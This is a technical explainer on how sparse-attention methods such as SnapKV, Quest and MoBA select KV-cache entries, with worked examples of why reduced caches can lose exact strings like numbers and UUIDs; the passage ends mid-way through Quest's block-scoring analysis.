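# Sparse attention by KV-cache selection: how Quest, MoBA and SnapKV choose what to read, and when they lose exact facts

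## Attention, the key-value cache and the cost of a fixed budget

Sparse attention by KV-cache selection is a family of techniques for running language models on long texts with less computation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. It stores some numbers for every token it has read, and normally rereads all of them to write each new token. On a long prompt, this takes up much of the running time. Selection methods let the model read only part of what it has stored, under a fixed budget such as one sixteenth. SnapKV (2024) chooses what to keep once, at the end of the prompt, and deletes the rest. Quest (2024) chooses again for every generated token. MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention, 2025) works mainly while the model reads the prompt, and picks blocks of text by the average of the numbers stored for each block. All three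 can fail when the model must repeat a number, password or identifier exactly, because it can't work out a missing digit from the rest of the text.

### Attention over all entries and over a subset

Most large language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Attention is the part of each layer that lets a token use information from the tokens before it. Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, and each head computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys like labels on the earlier tokens, and the values are the content behind those labels. A token's key and value in one layer and one head make up an entry. The KV cache keeps all the entries in memory so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

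To use an entry, the head multiplies the current query with the entry's key, component by component, and adds up the products. The sum is large when query and key point the same way. The head then divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vector, and applies softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1. For a query q and entries 1 to n, the weights and the head's output z are

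$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i$$

The output is a weighted average of the values. Selection leaves the formula alone and shortens the sums. Wei and Gulcehre (2026), in *Augmenting Attention with Exponentially Decaying Memory Improves Query-Aware KV Sparsity*, describe Quest, MoBA and SnapKV alike as a two-step procedure: a selector scores the candidates and keeps the best K of them, and attention then runs over that set, here S, and nothing else:

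$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{z} = \sum_{i \in S} \tilde{\alpha}_i v_i$$

The denominator now covers only S, so the weights of the chosen entries still add up to 1, no matter which entries the selector left out. For example, suppose a text gives a gate code, 7, and a room number, 3, and the model has just written "the gate code is". One head scores four entries, and the scores below already include the division.

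| Entry | Score | Weight, all four entries | Weight, "7" left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 4 | 0.83 | none |
| "3" | 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| "code" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| "The" | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

With all four entries, the output is mostly the value stored for "7". Without that entry, softmax divides its weight among the other three, and the room number's share rises from 11% to 67%. The head still outputs an ordinary-looking average, with no sign that an entry is missing, and the model goes on to write a digit, probably the wrong one. Dropping "The" instead would have moved the weight on "7" only from 0.83 to 0.84, which is why selection does little harm when it drops the right entries.

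*SpargeAttention2*, a 2026 paper on sparse attention with trained masks, splits the total error into two parts. The dropped error is the contribution of the entries left out, here 0.83 times the value of "7". The renormalisation error comes from inflating the weights of the remaining entries. Those entries held 17% of the total weight, so softmax multiplies each of their weights by about 5.9. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, compared keeping the original weights with rescaling them to sum to 1, and found that rescaling could substantially reduce the number of entries a model needs. Rescaling helps when the remaining entries include the right ones, but otherwise it amplifies the wrong ones.

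A real model has many heads and layers, so a miss in one head may not spoil an answer, but misses across all of them can. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, ran a thirty-turn conversation with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and deleted all but 15% of its cache. The user had given the office wifi password in turn 21. When asked for it ten turns later, the model made up a password with 97.7% confidence. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also warns that a compressed model can lose evidence and that users cannot always see the resulting errors.

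### Prefill, decoding and the size of the cache

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt, computes the queries, keys and values of every token in every layer, fills the cache and produces the first output token. In decoding it writes the remaining tokens one by one.

Prefill is heavy on computation because every token attends to itself and to all tokens before it. A prompt of n tokens gives about n²/2 query-key pairs per head, which is 134 million pairs at 16,384 tokens and 537 million at 32,768. The work in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to prompt length, so attention's share of the total rises as prompts get longer. For the Qwen 2.5 models, *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at 40% of prefill operations for 16K tokens, 68% for 64K and 80% for 128K. Skipping four fifths of the pairs therefore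 speeds up prefill by a factor of only 1.5 at 16K tokens and 2.8 at 128K. These factors are based on operation counts, and real timings depend on the hardware and the code.

Decoding requires a lot of memory traffic. Each new token has a single query, which takes little computation, but the processor must fetch every key and value from memory to process it. The cache grows linearly with the length of the text, and *Make Each Token Count* (2026) notes that the total work of attention over a long generation grows with the square of that length.

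The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Quest*, worked it out for Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, at a length of 32K tokens:

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 32,768 tokens × 32 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes per number = 16 GB

Each token takes up half a megabyte, spread over 1,024 entries (32 layers times 32 heads). On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, reading the 16 GB cache took at least 11 milliseconds, or about 53% of the time for one decoding step. The processor also has to read about 14 GB of weights at every step (seven billion at 2 bytes each), so the cache accounts for 16 of the 30 GB read. Generating a 512-token answer requires more than 8,000 GB of cache reads, which take about 5.6 seconds. Tang and colleagues report that decoding takes over 86% of the total time for a 16K-token prompt and a 512-token answer.

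Newer models have smaller caches for their size, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache takes about 4 GB at 32K tokens. Today's longer prompts cancel the saving, since the same model needs 16 GB at 128K tokens. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) puts the cache at tens or even hundreds of gigabytes for long contexts.

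The gain from reading less also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the machine serves at once. The processor reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, but it reads a separate cache for each request. Nawrot and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen 2.5 serving a single request, the cache accounts for 7% of memory reads at 16K tokens and 35% at 128K. With 64 requests, the range is 80% to 97%. A person running one model on one machine may therefore gain little from sparse decoding, while a busy server gains a lot.

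With a budget of 1/16, each query in Llama-7B at 32K tokens reads 2,048 entries per head, which reduces cache reads from 16 GB to 1 GB per step. Cache reads take 53% of the step time, so even eliminating them would make decoding only a little over twice as fast. Many papers report sparsity, the fraction of entries skipped, instead of budget. A budget of 1/16 is a sparsity of 15/16, or about 94%.

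### Unit, moment, and what happens to the rest

Every selection method has to settle three things.

One design choice is whether a selector judges single tokens or blocks, which are runs of consecutive entries that it takes or skips together (the Quest paper calls them pages). Judging single tokens lets it keep a seven-digit number and drop the sentence around it. Blocks are faster to score, because one summary represents many entries, and faster to read from memory, because their entries are adjacent. But with 64-entry blocks and a 4,096-token prompt, a budget of 1/16 allows each query only four blocks, and the query can't read a fact outside them. The selector may also have trouble finding the right block, because the summary has to represent the fact along with everything around it.

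Methods also differ in when they choose which cache entries to read and how many queries each choice serves. During decoding, a method can make a fresh choice at each step because there is only one query. Prefill has thousands of queries at once, and scoring every key for every query would take as much compute as the attention it is meant to replace. Methods for prefill therefore compare queries with block summaries or pick a set of tokens for all queries to share. A method can also choose once, when the prompt ends, and use that selection for the whole answer. This takes the least compute, but it relies on the end of the prompt to indicate what the answer will need.

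The remaining choice is what to do with the entries that were not selected. Full-cache selection keeps them in memory, which saves reading time but no space, and a later query can still read them. Eviction deletes them, which saves both time and space, but later queries can no longer read them. *Make Each Token Count* includes this restriction in its formula as a rule that an evicted token can never re-enter the cache.

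| Method | Unit | When it chooses | Phase it speeds up | Unselected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | token | once, at the end of the prompt | decoding | deleted |
| Quest | block | for every generated token | decoding | kept |
| MoBA | block | for each token of the prompt | prefill | kept |

Xie and Alanwar proved that the entries left after eviction are not enough to calculate how much error it caused. Their proof covers selectors that follow a fixed rule and use keys and scores but not values. Adding a large vector to the values of the deleted entries would not change which entries such a selector keeps, so the retained cache would stay the same. The output of the full cache would change, however, and a larger vector would change it more. The same retained cache is therefore compatible with both a tiny error and an enormous one. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, they shuffled the deleted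 values in six different ways. The true error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, while every statistic of the retained cache stayed identical to the last bit.

Nawrot and colleagues add a fourth design question, how to divide the budget among layers and heads. SnapKV and Quest give every head the same amount, but the right amount may depend on the length of the text. Mudarisov and colleagues let nine open models read only the N entries with the highest attention weights, at every head, layer and query, and looked for the smallest N that kept the loss in prediction quality within a set limit. When they lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens and scored the same final 128 tokens each time, the required N rose more slowly than the context length, so the required fraction of entries fell.

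Part of that rise could be due to useful material in the added text, so in another experiment they held one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. The background pushed the fact's tokens down the attention ranking, and several models needed substantially more cache entries to answer as well as before. Qwen needed a smaller increase, and not a steady one. This selector used the true attention weights. Practical methods have to estimate them, and they have less room for error when a fact ranks lower.

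### Needle tests and the eight RULER tasks

The usual way to check whether a model can still reach a given entry is a needle test, in which a tester hides a fact in a long text, the haystack, and asks the model for it. The fact is typically a random number, so the model cannot know it from training or infer it from the surrounding text. The most common collection is RULER, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) built at NVIDIA. Eight of its thirteen tasks are needle tests. Each needle is a sentence that ties a key to a value, such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question comes at the end of the text. (This key is a word in the prompt, unrelated to the key vectors in the cache.) Values are seven-digit numbers or UUIDs, the 32-digit codes that software uses as unique labels. The short names below are those of Wei and Gulcehre.

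| Task | What the text hides | Surrounding text | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | one number | repeated filler sentences | the number |
| S-2 | one number | essays | the number |
| S-3 | one UUID | essays | the UUID |
| MK-1 | four numbers, each with its own key | essays | the number for one key |
| MK-2 | numbers, each with its own key | only more needles of the same kind | the number for one key |
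| MK-3 | UUIDs, each with a UUID as its key | only more needles of the same kind | the UUID for one key |
| MV | four numbers that share one key | essays | all four numbers |
| MQ | four numbers, each with its own key | essays | all four numbers |

S stands for single, MK for multiple keys, MV for multiple values and MQ for multiple queries. Wei and Gulcehre describe S-3 as a UUID among similar needles, but in RULER's own settings the UUID is the only needle, hidden in essays, and competing needles first appear in MK-1. S-3 therefore tests whether a method can reproduce a long string, while MK-2 tests whether it can tell one short string from many similar ones. MK-3 tests both.

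The original RULER results date from 2024, so their ranking of models is out of date, but the errors are still informative because those models had their full cache. Nearly all of them found a single number in filler or essays. Yi-34B, which supports contexts of up to 200K tokens, sometimes returned incomplete UUIDs on inputs beyond 128K. When the haystack consisted entirely of needles, it lost about 40 points at 256K and often returned a value located near the correct one. Some failures on these tasks therefore come from the model, and a low score under a 1/16 budget counts against the selector only to the extent that the same model does better with its full cache.

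### Why a random string has to be copied token by token

If a selector misses one word of an ordinary sentence, the model can often infer it from grammar and general knowledge. But in a random string such as a UUID, the first eight digits don't help predict the ninth, which has sixteen possible values, so the model can get it right reliably only by looking it up.

The lookup seems to work by matching. As Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), the model matches the part it has already copied to its earlier occurrence in the prompt and retrieves the token that comes next. It repeats this for each token, so each step needs a different entry from the source. This also explains why current models copy random text almost flawlessly but lose track of their position in long runs of the same letter, where every position looks like its neighbours. In *Frontier Language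 Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, strings chosen for their repeated patterns. Every model miscopied many of the strings, though all of them fitted easily into its context. Isolated random numbers and UUIDs are easier to copy, so if a model copies them with its full cache but fails with a reduced one, the selection is probably the cause.

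Only a few attention heads copy facts from the context. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu et al., 2024) scores each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens for which it attends most strongly to the token the model is about to write. In the models tested, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Switching off about 50 of the top heads brought needle accuracy below 50% in every model, while switching off random heads reduced it far less. When only the strongest heads were switched off, the models returned part of the needle. They would say to eat a sandwich in San Francisco, for example, but leave out Dolores Park. With more heads switched off, they wrote fluent but invented answers. Even with every head active, a model sometimes copied from the wrong passage because its retrieval heads attended to it.

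A selector's success therefore depends on whether these few heads find the right entry at every step. Wei and Gulcehre measure this with a hit rate, in which a head scores 1 on an example if its selected entries include the required answer position at every decoding step, and 0 otherwise. This condition is harder to meet for long strings. If a selector finds the right entry 99% of the time and its misses are independent, it gets through seven steps without a miss in 93% of cases, but through 32 steps in only 72%. An exact-match test fails an answer with even one wrong digit. Independence is a simplification, because neighbouring digits tend to share a block and to be selected or missed together. A tokeniser may also pack several digits into one token, which reduces the number of steps, and other heads may make up for a miss.

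## SnapKV: choosing once, at the end of the prompt

Before the answer is generated, an eviction method has to predict which cache entries the answer will need. Earlier eviction rules based this prediction on a token's position or on the attention it had already received. SnapKV bases it on the attention from the last few prompt tokens to the rest of the prompt.

### Eviction rules before SnapKV

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens of a text and the most recent ones, and deletes everything in between. Xiao, Tian and colleagues explain why the first four matter in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and trained models put it on the opening tokens, whatever their content. The paper measures the effect with perplexity, which is higher when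 a model predicts the next token badly. On Llama-2-13B with room for 1,024 tokens, keeping only the latest 1,024 gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the first four and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40. The model stays fluent but loses the facts in the deleted part. In a test with room for 2,048 tokens, a version of Llama-2-7B answered 75% of the questions about a line 1,840 tokens back and none about a line 2,300 tokens back.

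H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), adds up the attention that each token has received so far. It keeps the tokens with the highest totals along with a window of recent ones, and deletes one token per step once the cache is full. The method is based on a measurement of the open model OPT, in which more than 95% of the attention weights in almost every layer were below one hundredth of the largest weight in their row. The running total favors older tokens, because they have had more time to collect attention.

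TOVA (Token Omission Via Attention), from *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024), deletes at each step the token that receives the least attention from the newest one, averaged over the heads of a layer. It uses no running total of attention and no fixed window. On texts of up to 4,096 tokens, an eighth to a quarter of the cache was enough to predict the text of books and to write summaries, but answering questions about details in scientific papers took half.

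All three rules start deleting entries as soon as the cache is full. In a long prompt with the question at the end, that happens before the model has processed the question.

### How SnapKV chooses

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, had a different workload in mind: a long document, codebase or conversation, followed by a fairly short answer. SnapKV lets each layer process the whole prompt, including the question, and only then deletes. It needs no training. Every head in every layer goes through the same steps:

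1. The last W tokens of the prompt form the observation window. Li and colleagues used windows of 16, 32 and 64 tokens.
2. For each earlier token, the head adds up the attention weights that the W window tokens give it. The paper calls this sum a vote.
3. Pooling replaces each vote with the largest vote among the token and its neighbours up to r positions away on either side.
4. With a budget of B entries, the head keeps the B − W earlier tokens with the highest pooled votes, and all W tokens of the window.
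5. The code copies the keys and values of these tokens into a new, smaller cache and drops the old one.

If the window tokens are t, the earlier tokens are i and j, and the attention weight from t to i is a, the votes s and the pooled votes are

$$s_i = \sum_{t \in \text{window}} a_{t,i}, \qquad \tilde{s}_i = \max_{|j-i| \le r} s_j$$

The notation follows *A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026), a chapter on designing AI software and hardware together that two of the SnapKV authors co-wrote. The chapter differs from the original code in one detail. It makes each window token's attention weights add up to 1 over the earlier tokens alone, while the code computes them over the whole prompt and then drops the weights on window tokens. In the code, a window token that attends mostly to other window tokens therefore contributes less to the vote.

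The budget of B tokens applies only to the prompt. SnapKV deletes nothing from a prompt shorter than B, and it keeps the entries of all generated tokens. It selects prompt tokens separately for each head, so a token can be kept in one head and deleted from another. If the few heads that copy facts lose a digit, keeping it in other heads may not help.

### How well the last window predicts the answer

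The method depends on the tokens at the end of the prompt attending to the same places as the answer will. To check this, Li and colleagues took exchanges from the UltraChat dialogue dataset with prompts above 3,000 tokens and answers above 512. They cut the prompts into windows of 128 tokens and noted which prompt tokens got the most attention from each of the last 20 windows. The list from the final window closely matched the tokens the model attended to while answering. They then divided the answers into four windows of 128 tokens, and the match with the final prompt window stayed high through all four.

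That is good evidence for chat answers of about 500 tokens but weaker evidence for exact strings, because the measure is an average over many entries. SnapKV's hit rate is the share of important entries that the vote selected, where an entry is important if its attention weight during generation exceeds a set threshold. A head can therefore score 95% and still lack one digit of a password. Wei and Gulcehre's hit rate instead requires the answer position at every step.

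The choice also depends heavily on the question. Using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Li and colleagues compared the entries selected for different instructions about the same document, across 1,083 pairs of instructions covering meeting transcripts, research papers and collections of reviews. The overlap fell towards the later layers, so two questions about one document need partly different entries. They see this as a weakness of methods that apply a fixed rule to every prompt. It also means that a cache cut down for one question may lack entries the next question needs.

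In *Lookahead Q-Cache*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured how much the last window misses. They had a model summarise government reports and recorded which 1,024 entries the whole answer would have selected. They then moved an eight-token window along the prompt and into the answer, counting how many of those entries it found. Windows near the end of the prompt found more than earlier ones, as Li and colleagues had reported. The share jumped when the window included just one or two tokens of the answer, even if they came from a poor answer written with a heavily reduced cache. The last tokens of the prompt are therefore the best guide available before generation starts, but a much worse one than the first token or two of the answer.

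The match also weakens when a model writes out long reasoning. In *G-KV*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 512 tokens of solutions to competition mathematics problems, written by a reasoning model with seven billion weights. They split these tokens into four windows and found that the windows attended to partly different tokens. The smaller the fraction of tokens they kept, the less the windows agreed.

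SnapKV's votes also favour tokens near the end of the prompt. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (Roy, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a multiple-choice example in which the correct option came first and got very little attention, while layer after layer kept the last few tokens of the prompt. When all heads and layers keep the same tokens, the cache holds fewer distinct tokens overall. On a set of trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, SnapKV's score fell along with the number of distinct tokens left anywhere in the cache.

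Window size matters because the window's tokens both vote and take up places in the budget, whether or not the answer needs them. A window of 16 tokens uses under 2% of a budget of 1,024 but a quarter of a budget of 64. *ECOKV* (2026) reports that a very small window, even a single token, can give substantially better results because it leaves more places for selected tokens. A much larger window wouldn't improve the voting either. *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about the 25 most recent queries reflect where the model is currently attending. It attributes this to RoPE, the rotation that most current models use to encode a token's position in its query.

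### Pooling, and how long an answer it can save

Pooling is the step that matters most for exact facts. The model looks up a string one token at a time, so the window at the end of the prompt attends mainly to the first token of the answer. Li and colleagues note that if SnapKV kept only the tokens with the highest votes, the model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and make up the rest.

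Suppose a head has nine earlier tokens and room for four of them besides the window. The answer is a number that the tokeniser splits into three tokens, at positions 2 to 4. The first gets a vote of 0.9 and the other two get 0.1 each. Two unrelated tokens, at positions 6 and 8, get 0.3 each. Pooling covers five positions (r = 2).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
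| Part of the answer | | yes | yes | yes | | | | | |
| Vote | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Kept without pooling | | yes | tie | tie | | yes | | yes | |
| Pooled vote | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kept with pooling | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | | | |

Without pooling, positions 2, 6 and 8 take three of the four places. Positions 3 and 4 tie for the last one, so the number loses a token either way. With pooling, the 0.9 at position 2 spreads to positions 1, 3 and 4, and all of the number's tokens are kept. Pooling also spreads a high vote backwards, so one place goes to position 1, which the answer doesn't need.

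If the number is one token longer, it runs from position 2 to position 5. Position 5 is three places from the peak, and its pooled vote is only 0.3, so the head again keeps positions 1 to 4 and drops the last token of the number. Keeping a fifth position might not save that token, because positions 6 to 9 have the same pooled vote and one of them could be chosen instead.

A single peak generally protects the r tokens after it. Li and colleagues pooled over 5, 7 or 13 positions in different experiments, which protects two, three or six tokens after each peak. A UUID takes well over ten tokens, so it survives whole only if several of its tokens get high votes. With pooling over five positions, those peaks must be no more than five positions apart. Pooling over more positions protects longer strings but uses up the budget faster. With a budget of 1,024 and a window of 16, a head has 1,008 places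 to fill, enough for about 200 isolated peaks at five places each.

Yildirim and colleagues add that pooling raises the scores of a chosen token's neighbours but doesn't guarantee that SnapKV keeps them. If many tokens in the prompt have high votes, SnapKV drops a weaker peak along with its neighbours.

Li and colleagues tested pooling on a version of LongEval-Lines, a needle test made entirely of similar lines. Each line links a random pair of words, such as "makeshift-penguin", to a random five-digit number, and the model has to return the number for one pair. This is close to the MK-2 task in RULER. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with a window of 16 and pooling over five positions, on prompts of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. With pooling, the model found the right values on prompts of up to about 16,000 tokens. Without it, accuracy was much lower, and some answers were only partly correct.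 Taking the maximum or the average of the neighbouring votes gave similar results.

### Results from 2024

The SnapKV paper tested models that are now old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. They still show which tasks the models did worse on when the cache shrank.

In one needle test, LWM-Text-Chat-1M, a 7B model that accepts up to a million tokens, had to find a short sentence in unrelated text. SnapKV kept 1,024 entries per head at every prompt length, or about one token in 370 at the longest, 380,000 tokens. The model found the needle reliably up to 140,000 tokens and did slightly worse after that. With the full cache, it ran out of memory at 33,000 tokens on the same graphics card, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to SnapKV and how much to the model itself.

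A test on Command-R, a 35B model from Cohere, did include a full-cache baseline. Li and colleagues kept up to 4,096 entries for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and repeated the test eight times with the surrounding text in a different order. The average score was 9.866 with the full cache and 9.819 with SnapKV. This is a very small loss for budgets as low as 1/32 of the prompt, though the test again used a single needle.

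LongBench, a collection of 16 tasks, covers question answering, summaries, code completion and classification. Li and colleagues ran four models on it with prompts averaging about 13,000 tokens and budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 entries, and they describe the drop in accuracy as negligible. That is fair for many of the tasks. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several passages, LWM scored 24.57 with the full cache and 24.61 with 1,024 entries. It isn't fair for GovReport, where the model summarises a long government report and the score measures overlap with a human-written summary:

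| Model | Full cache | 4,096 entries | 2,048 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWM-Text-Chat-1M | 27.97 | 25.34 | 21.60 | 19.79 |
| LongChat-7B | 30.89 | 28.55 | 26.30 | 23.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.85 | 30.74 | 28.81 | 25.89 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 34.25 | 32.64 | 30.19 | 27.77 |

At 1,024 entries, LWM lost 29% of its score and the other three models lost 19% to 24%. All four models' scores fell with each cut in the budget. A summary needs material from the whole report, and an instruction to summarise probably gives the window little information about which parts to keep.

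On Mistral-7B, SnapKV beat H2O on 11 of the 16 tasks even though it kept 1,024 entries and H2O kept 4,096. H2O did better on GovReport, scoring 30.0 to SnapKV's 25.89.

With smaller budgets, the losses spread to other tasks. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested SnapKV on Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, the model scored 29.93 with its full cache, 24.65 with a budget of 512 entries, 21.48 with 256 and 19.11 with 128. On the trivia questions, its score fell only from 92.14 to 90.24 at 128 entries, possibly because the model learned many of the answers in training and doesn't need the passage.

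### Speed, memory and the costs that remain

The paper's summary gives a 3.6-fold speedup and an 8.2-fold memory gain for 16,000-token prompts. Both figures are for LWM with two requests at once and 2,048 entries per head. With the full cache, each new token took more than 100 milliseconds at that length, and the time grew with the prompt. With SnapKV, it stayed under 40 milliseconds for prompts of any length, because the number of prompt entries to read stayed the same.

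The speedup is larger than the reduction in memory traffic would suggest. A 7B Llama-type model has 14 GB of weights and a cache of about 8 GB per request at 16,000 tokens, so it reads about 30 GB per step when decoding two requests together. SnapKV reduces this to about 16 GB, which would make decoding a little less than twice as fast. The rest of the gain probably came from the way the 2024 baseline software handled a large cache, so the speedup would be smaller over a more efficient baseline.

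The 8.2 is a ratio of prompt lengths. With two requests, the baseline ran out of memory beyond 16,000 tokens, while SnapKV reached 131,000, and 131 divided by 16 is 8.2. Yildirim and colleagues later describe the same figure as a reduction in cache memory, but the experiment didn't measure that. The cache may not have been the baseline's main problem. At 33,000 tokens, where the baseline failed on a single request, the weights and cache of such a model take up about 30 GB of the card's 80 GB. Some software stores the full table of attention weights while it processes a layer, and at that length the table takes about 70 GB for 32 heads at 2 bytes per number. If the baseline did this, its limit came largely from the table.

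SnapKV also saves memory during prefill. Its code works on one layer at a time, so it can shrink each layer's cache before the next layer fills its own. At half a megabyte per token, the full cache for 380,000 tokens would take about 190 GB, more than a single 80 GB card can hold.

SnapKV doesn't save any computation in prefill, so the first token of the answer arrives no sooner. Li and colleagues timed Mistral-7B on answers of 512 tokens. With the full cache, generation took most of the total time. With SnapKV, reading the prompt and generating the answer took roughly equal time for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Eliminating the remaining generation time would therefore only about halve the total.

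SnapKV also poses a practical difficulty because it needs attention weights, which the fast software for computing attention doesn't output. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) lists FlashAttention among the techniques that operators commonly use in production. FlashAttention splits the attention computation into pieces that fit into the processor's small on-chip memory. Mao and colleagues point out that it never writes the weights to main memory, where a selector could read them. This is worst for H2O, which needs the weights at every step. The original H2O code replaces FlashAttention with a slower method that stores the full table of weights.

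SnapKV has less of this problem because it needs the attention weights only once and only for the window. Its code computes them separately from the window's queries and the prompt's keys. For 16 window tokens and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, this takes about 262,000 query-key pairs per head, or 0.2% of the 134 million in the full computation. NVIDIA's library of compression methods is consistent with this. It scores tokens for SnapKV by the average attention weight of the last queries, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The page mentions the slower attention mode only for a method that uses all the weights. SnapKV still requires adding the extra step to each model's attention code.

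PagedAttention makes it harder to reclaim memory from deleted entries. Mao and colleagues describe a typical system in which each block holds the entries of about 16 tokens and can be reused only when it is empty. In their example, a method deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, but the remaining 1,600 are spread over about 1,000 blocks, so nearly all the blocks stay in use. The problem is most serious for methods that delete repeatedly during decoding. SnapKV deletes once and copies the surviving entries into a new, compact cache, so its own code avoids the problem. A paged system would need a similar copying step to free the memory.

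## Quest: choosing again for every generated token

SnapKV has to predict which cache entries the answer will depend on before the model generates any of it. Quest chooses again for every token, using that token's query. Tang and colleagues show why this matters with the prompt "A is B. C is D. A is", which should continue with "B". In one head in the 16th layer of Llama-2-7B, the final "is" attends strongly to "B", while the tokens before that "is", including "D", attend to "B" very little. A rule such as H2O, which ranks entries by the attention they have received so far, would put "B" near the bottom one token before it is needed.

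Tang and colleagues also measured the effect on a 10,000-token prompt, using LongChat-7B, an open model that accepts 32,000 tokens. At each decoding step, they took the ten tokens with the highest attention weights under the full cache and counted how many each method still read. H2O missed many because it had already deleted them. Quest kept reading close to 100% of the top ten.

At every step, Quest scores blocks of the cache by reading only a short summary of each one. Scoring every key would require reading all the keys, which make up half the cache, so it would save at most half of the memory traffic.

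### Scoring a block by its extremes

Quest divides each head's cache into blocks of 16 consecutive entries. For each block it stores two extra vectors, each as long as a key. The vector m holds the smallest value that any key in the block has in each dimension, and M holds the largest. In Llama-7B, where a key has 128 dimensions, two vectors of 128 numbers stand in for 16 keys. The procedure has four steps:

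1. When a token enters the cache, the head compares its key with m and M of the current block, one dimension at a time. It lowers m or raises M wherever the new key falls outside the range.
2. At each decoding step, the head computes the query q of the newest token and uses it to score every block j.
3. The head picks the K blocks with the highest scores.
4. Ordinary attention then runs over the entries in those blocks, using their original keys and values.

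The score adds up, over all dimensions i, the larger of two products:

$$s_j(q) = \sum_i \max(q_i\, m_{j,i},\; q_i\, M_{j,i})$$

In each dimension, the larger product comes from M if the query's value is positive and from m if it is negative. Suppose q is (2, −1) and a block holds the keys (1, 3), (4, 2) and (0, −1). Then m is (0, −1) and M is (4, 3). The first dimension contributes 8 (2 times 4) and the second contributes 1 (−1 times −1), so the block scores 9. The true scores of the three keys are −1, 6 and 1.

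Quest uses the summaries only to choose blocks. The head then reads the entries in the chosen blocks exactly as it would with a full cache. For the next token, Quest chooses again from all the blocks, including those that hold the model's own output, so it can choose a block that it skipped at the previous step.

*SANTA++* (2026), which compares Quest with a sampling-based method, lists further rules in a version adapted from Quest's reference code. The keys used in the summaries already include the position rotation, RoPE. The head reads at least three blocks, however small the budget. The last block, which may be only partly full, is scored like any other, and the head doesn't have to read either it or the first block. Wei and Gulcehre, by contrast, always include the first block and the nearby ones, and attribute this to the original design. Reserving these places makes a large difference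 when the budget is four blocks, so two papers that both report scores for "Quest" may have tested different selectors.

### A valid bound with the wrong ranking

A block's score is never lower than the true score of any key in it. To prove this, take any key k in the block. In every dimension, its value lies between the two extremes:

$$m_i \le k_i \le M_i$$

If the query is zero or positive in that dimension, multiplying by it keeps the order, so the product of query and key is at most the product of query and M. If the query is negative, multiplying reverses the order, and the product is at most the product of query and m. In both cases

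$$q_i k_i \le \max(q_i m_i,\; q_i M_i)$$

Adding up the dimensions gives the true score on the left and the block's score on the right:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i q_i k_i \;\le\; \sum_i \max(q_i m_i,\; q_i M_i) = s_j(q)$$

Attention later divides all scores by the square root of d, which doesn't change their order. Tang and colleagues argue from this bound that a selector should favour the blocks that could contain the highest score.

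A block that could contain a high score need not contain one, however. The two summary vectors describe a box around the keys, and the block's score is the value at the best corner of the box, where there may be no key at all. Take the query (1, 1) and two blocks of two keys each:

| Block | Keys | True scores | m | M | Quest's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 |
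| B | (3, −3) and (−3, 3) | 0 and 0 | (−3, −3) | (3, 3) | 6 |

Block A's score is exact because the corner (2, 2) is a real key. Block B's score of 6 comes from (3, 3), which is not a real key but combines the first dimension of one token with the second dimension of the other. With a budget of one block, Quest reads B and misses the answer in A. With the full cache, the key (2, 2) would receive 85% of the attention after the scores are divided by the square root of 2. With only block B, the head returns an even mix of two irrelevant values.

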